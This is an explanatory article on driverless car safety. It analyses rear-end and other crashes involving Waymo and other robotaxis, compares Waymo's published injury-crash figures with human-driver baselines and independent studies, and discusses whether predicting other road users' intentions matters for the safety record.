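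*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every US operator, including those that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was behind 0.12 times as often as it was in front (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Jang points out that if abrupt braking made other drivers more likely to hit these cars, the ratio would understate how often the cars hit others. He finds no sign of this, because driverless cars were not stationary at impact any more often than human-driven ones. This is weak reassurance, since a car hit a second after an emergency stop also counts as stationary.

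His figures for other kinds of crash are more suggestive. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. The driverless cars may have detected a hazard and stopped, which would have made the impact less severe, or they may have stopped where other drivers expected them to keep moving. Investigators would have to look at individual crashes to find out which.

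### Blameless and hard to predict

Some rear-end crashes have nothing to do with anyone misreading the car. In June 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, at 2:53 a.m. when an SUV came up at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit it from behind, according to the federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Waymo car could not have behaved more predictably.

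A car can also contribute to a crash without being legally at fault. Stern, reporting for Phoenix New Times, describes a 2020 collision that a police officer blamed on a Waymo car's sudden stop, though it was the officer who received the citation. Drivers have to leave enough room to stop, so the driver behind is usually legally at fault. A designer, however, needs to know whether the crash would have happened if the car had braked as the driver behind expected.

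Teoh and colleagues recorded both which vehicle ran into the other and which was the main contributor to the crash. Across all operators, 53 rear-end crashes met their reporting standard. The automated car ran into the other vehicle in three of them, but it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the automated car may have been the main contributor even though it didn't run into the other vehicle. Across all 159 crashes of every type, the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 14%. In the remaining 86% or so, the main contributor was somebody or something else.

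The companies write these crash descriptions, which may bias the figures. Jang used a language model to read them and told it to decide from the contact points alone which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded contact areas indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Teoh and colleagues relied on human readings of similar texts. People may be better at allowing for a company's wording, but nobody has checked those readings against video.

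Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looks at a more recent set: 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, 48 times from behind. These 48 break down as follows:

| What the Waymo car was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
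| Moving | 13 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars | 1 |

The ten crashes in the third and fourth rows are the most likely to have happened because the driver behind wrongly predicted what the car ahead would do, since some drivers would not have stopped there. Some of the 13 crashes in which the car was moving may belong with them. The same mistake can happen even at a stop sign, when a driver sees the car ahead start to move, looks left for a gap, and accelerates into the car, which has stopped again. In the one fatal crash among the 48, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a car park, and was thrown into the path of another vehicle.

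The clearest cases of an autonomous car contributing to a crash are those in which it stops in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, 30 m past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it over the next two minutes. The fifth, an SUV, swung out and collided with a pickup truck. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo car, but the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

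In Palo Alto, a Waymo car turning right stopped in the crosswalk to give way to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. A car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, stopped in a crosswalk for a turning driver, and someone on a scooter swerved to avoid the car but hit its corner. Each car blocked somebody's path by giving way. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggests judging such stops by whether they were lawful and whether a taxi would have made them. The second test better reflects what people on the street will have predicted.

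Crashes are too rare to show a designer quickly whether the car's stops surprise people. But a driverless car can measure the gap behind it and how fast the following driver is closing. To avoid running into a car that has already stopped, she must brake at a rate of at least

v² / (2d)

where v is her speed and d the gap. At 10 m/s and 12 m, that is 4.2 m/s², about twice what most drivers would find comfortable. The company could record this figure for every stop and note whether the reason for stopping was visible from behind. If drivers brake much harder when the reason is hidden, the car's stops are surprising them.

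### The safety record so far

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash counts next to the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance, on ordinary streets in the same parts of the same cities. For crashes with an injury, it raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% that nobody reports to the police. The intervals below, calculated from the published counts, account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

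| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–99.7%) |
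| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Rear-end crashes have fallen much less than the rest, and they now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected. We should expect this if the cars have removed most of the crashes they can control, because a car has limited influence over the driver behind it. Making Waymo's stops easier to predict is therefore now relevant to its largest category of injury crashes.

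The independent figures also show a reduction in crashes, but a smaller one. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40). By city, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 3% higher. Kidd, one of the researchers, told KJZZ (2026) that 64 crashes are too few to say that the cars do better in one city than another. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to confirm Waymo's figure for them.

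About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars can't be the main reason for Waymo's record, though, because crashes that set off an airbag are also down 82%, and airbags inflate in an empty car too.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Attentive drivers would be a higher standard, but researchers can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

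Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 0.022 per million miles, which would give about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in three, the difference could easily be luck. All of this also concerns only one company. Other operators don't publish enough mileage for anyone to work out a rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

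### Close calls and blocked roads

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. This is fair, since police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But it excludes crashes in which people are reacting to a car in the wrong place, like the one in which the truck fell off the freeway. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

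A stop that forces others to swerve but hurts nobody doesn't count either. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote that their Waymo car had reached the edge of its service area, braked sharply and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while several cars swerved round it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. Nobody has published rates of such events for driverless cars or human drivers, so we can't tell whether driverless cars cause more.

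Fleets can also fail all at once. In early April 2026, cars from the Chinese company Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Drivers have much less practice dealing with hundreds of stalled cars than with the single ones they encounter every day.

Confusion can continue after a crash. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* reports that the other driver left the scene in 43 of 88 crashes up to the end of 2024. Per mile, that was 2.4 times the rate for human drivers in the county. In 2022, one driver walked up to the Waymo car with her licence and registration, found nobody to give them to, and left. Waymo replies that it may report such crashes to the police more consistently than human drivers do, which is plausible for minor crashes.

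Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, would also measure the safety of riders and of people the car passes at the kerb (*Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, 2026). They accept that the cars crash less, but argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

### Does a good record make theory of mind unnecessary?

Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend, and the recall over school buses followed a change to that part of the software. The cars may not understand people as we do, and they injure far fewer of them than human drivers do, but this doesn't show that safe driving is possible without theory of mind. The record compares the cars only with human drivers, not with cars that drive without such predictions.

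The cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, a 93% reduction compared with human drivers, but that figure can't show whether predicting intentions helped. If the predictions prevented half of the crashes the cars would otherwise have had, there would have been 14 without them, and the reduction would still have been 85%. If the predictions instead did harm, and the cars would have had only three or four crashes without them, the reduction would have been about 96%. The observed reduction would be 93% in both cases.

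Much of the safety record may also have little to do with understanding people. The cars have no driver who could be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. This probably explains why they have so few single-vehicle crashes.

The record is much better evidence against the opposite claim, that a low crash rate requires human-like understanding. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that a self-driving system must understand the social interactions on the road, and that computers still struggle with this. If he is right, cars with a poor grasp of those interactions have had about a fifth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so human-like understanding can't be necessary for a low crash rate. It may still be necessary for driving that doesn't delay or confuse other people, which is closer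 to what the video study was about.

But human understanding does contribute to the cars' safety record. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff when their software has trouble interpreting a situation. Other road users also make up for the cars' mistakes, as four drivers did when they got round the car on the freeway before a fifth crashed. Nobody knows how much of the low crash rate depends on this help, or whether people will keep providing it when there are many more driverless cars.

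Comparing software releases would be more informative. If Waymo published separate crash data from before and after it changed how its cars predict intentions, the difference would be some evidence of how those predictions affect crashes. But at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% change with 80% probability would take about 530 million miles on each release. Waymo's fleet drives a little over four million miles a week, so each release would have to stay on the road for about two and a half years. Hard braking by drivers behind the cars is far more common than injury crashes, so a company that recorded it could compare two releases much sooner.
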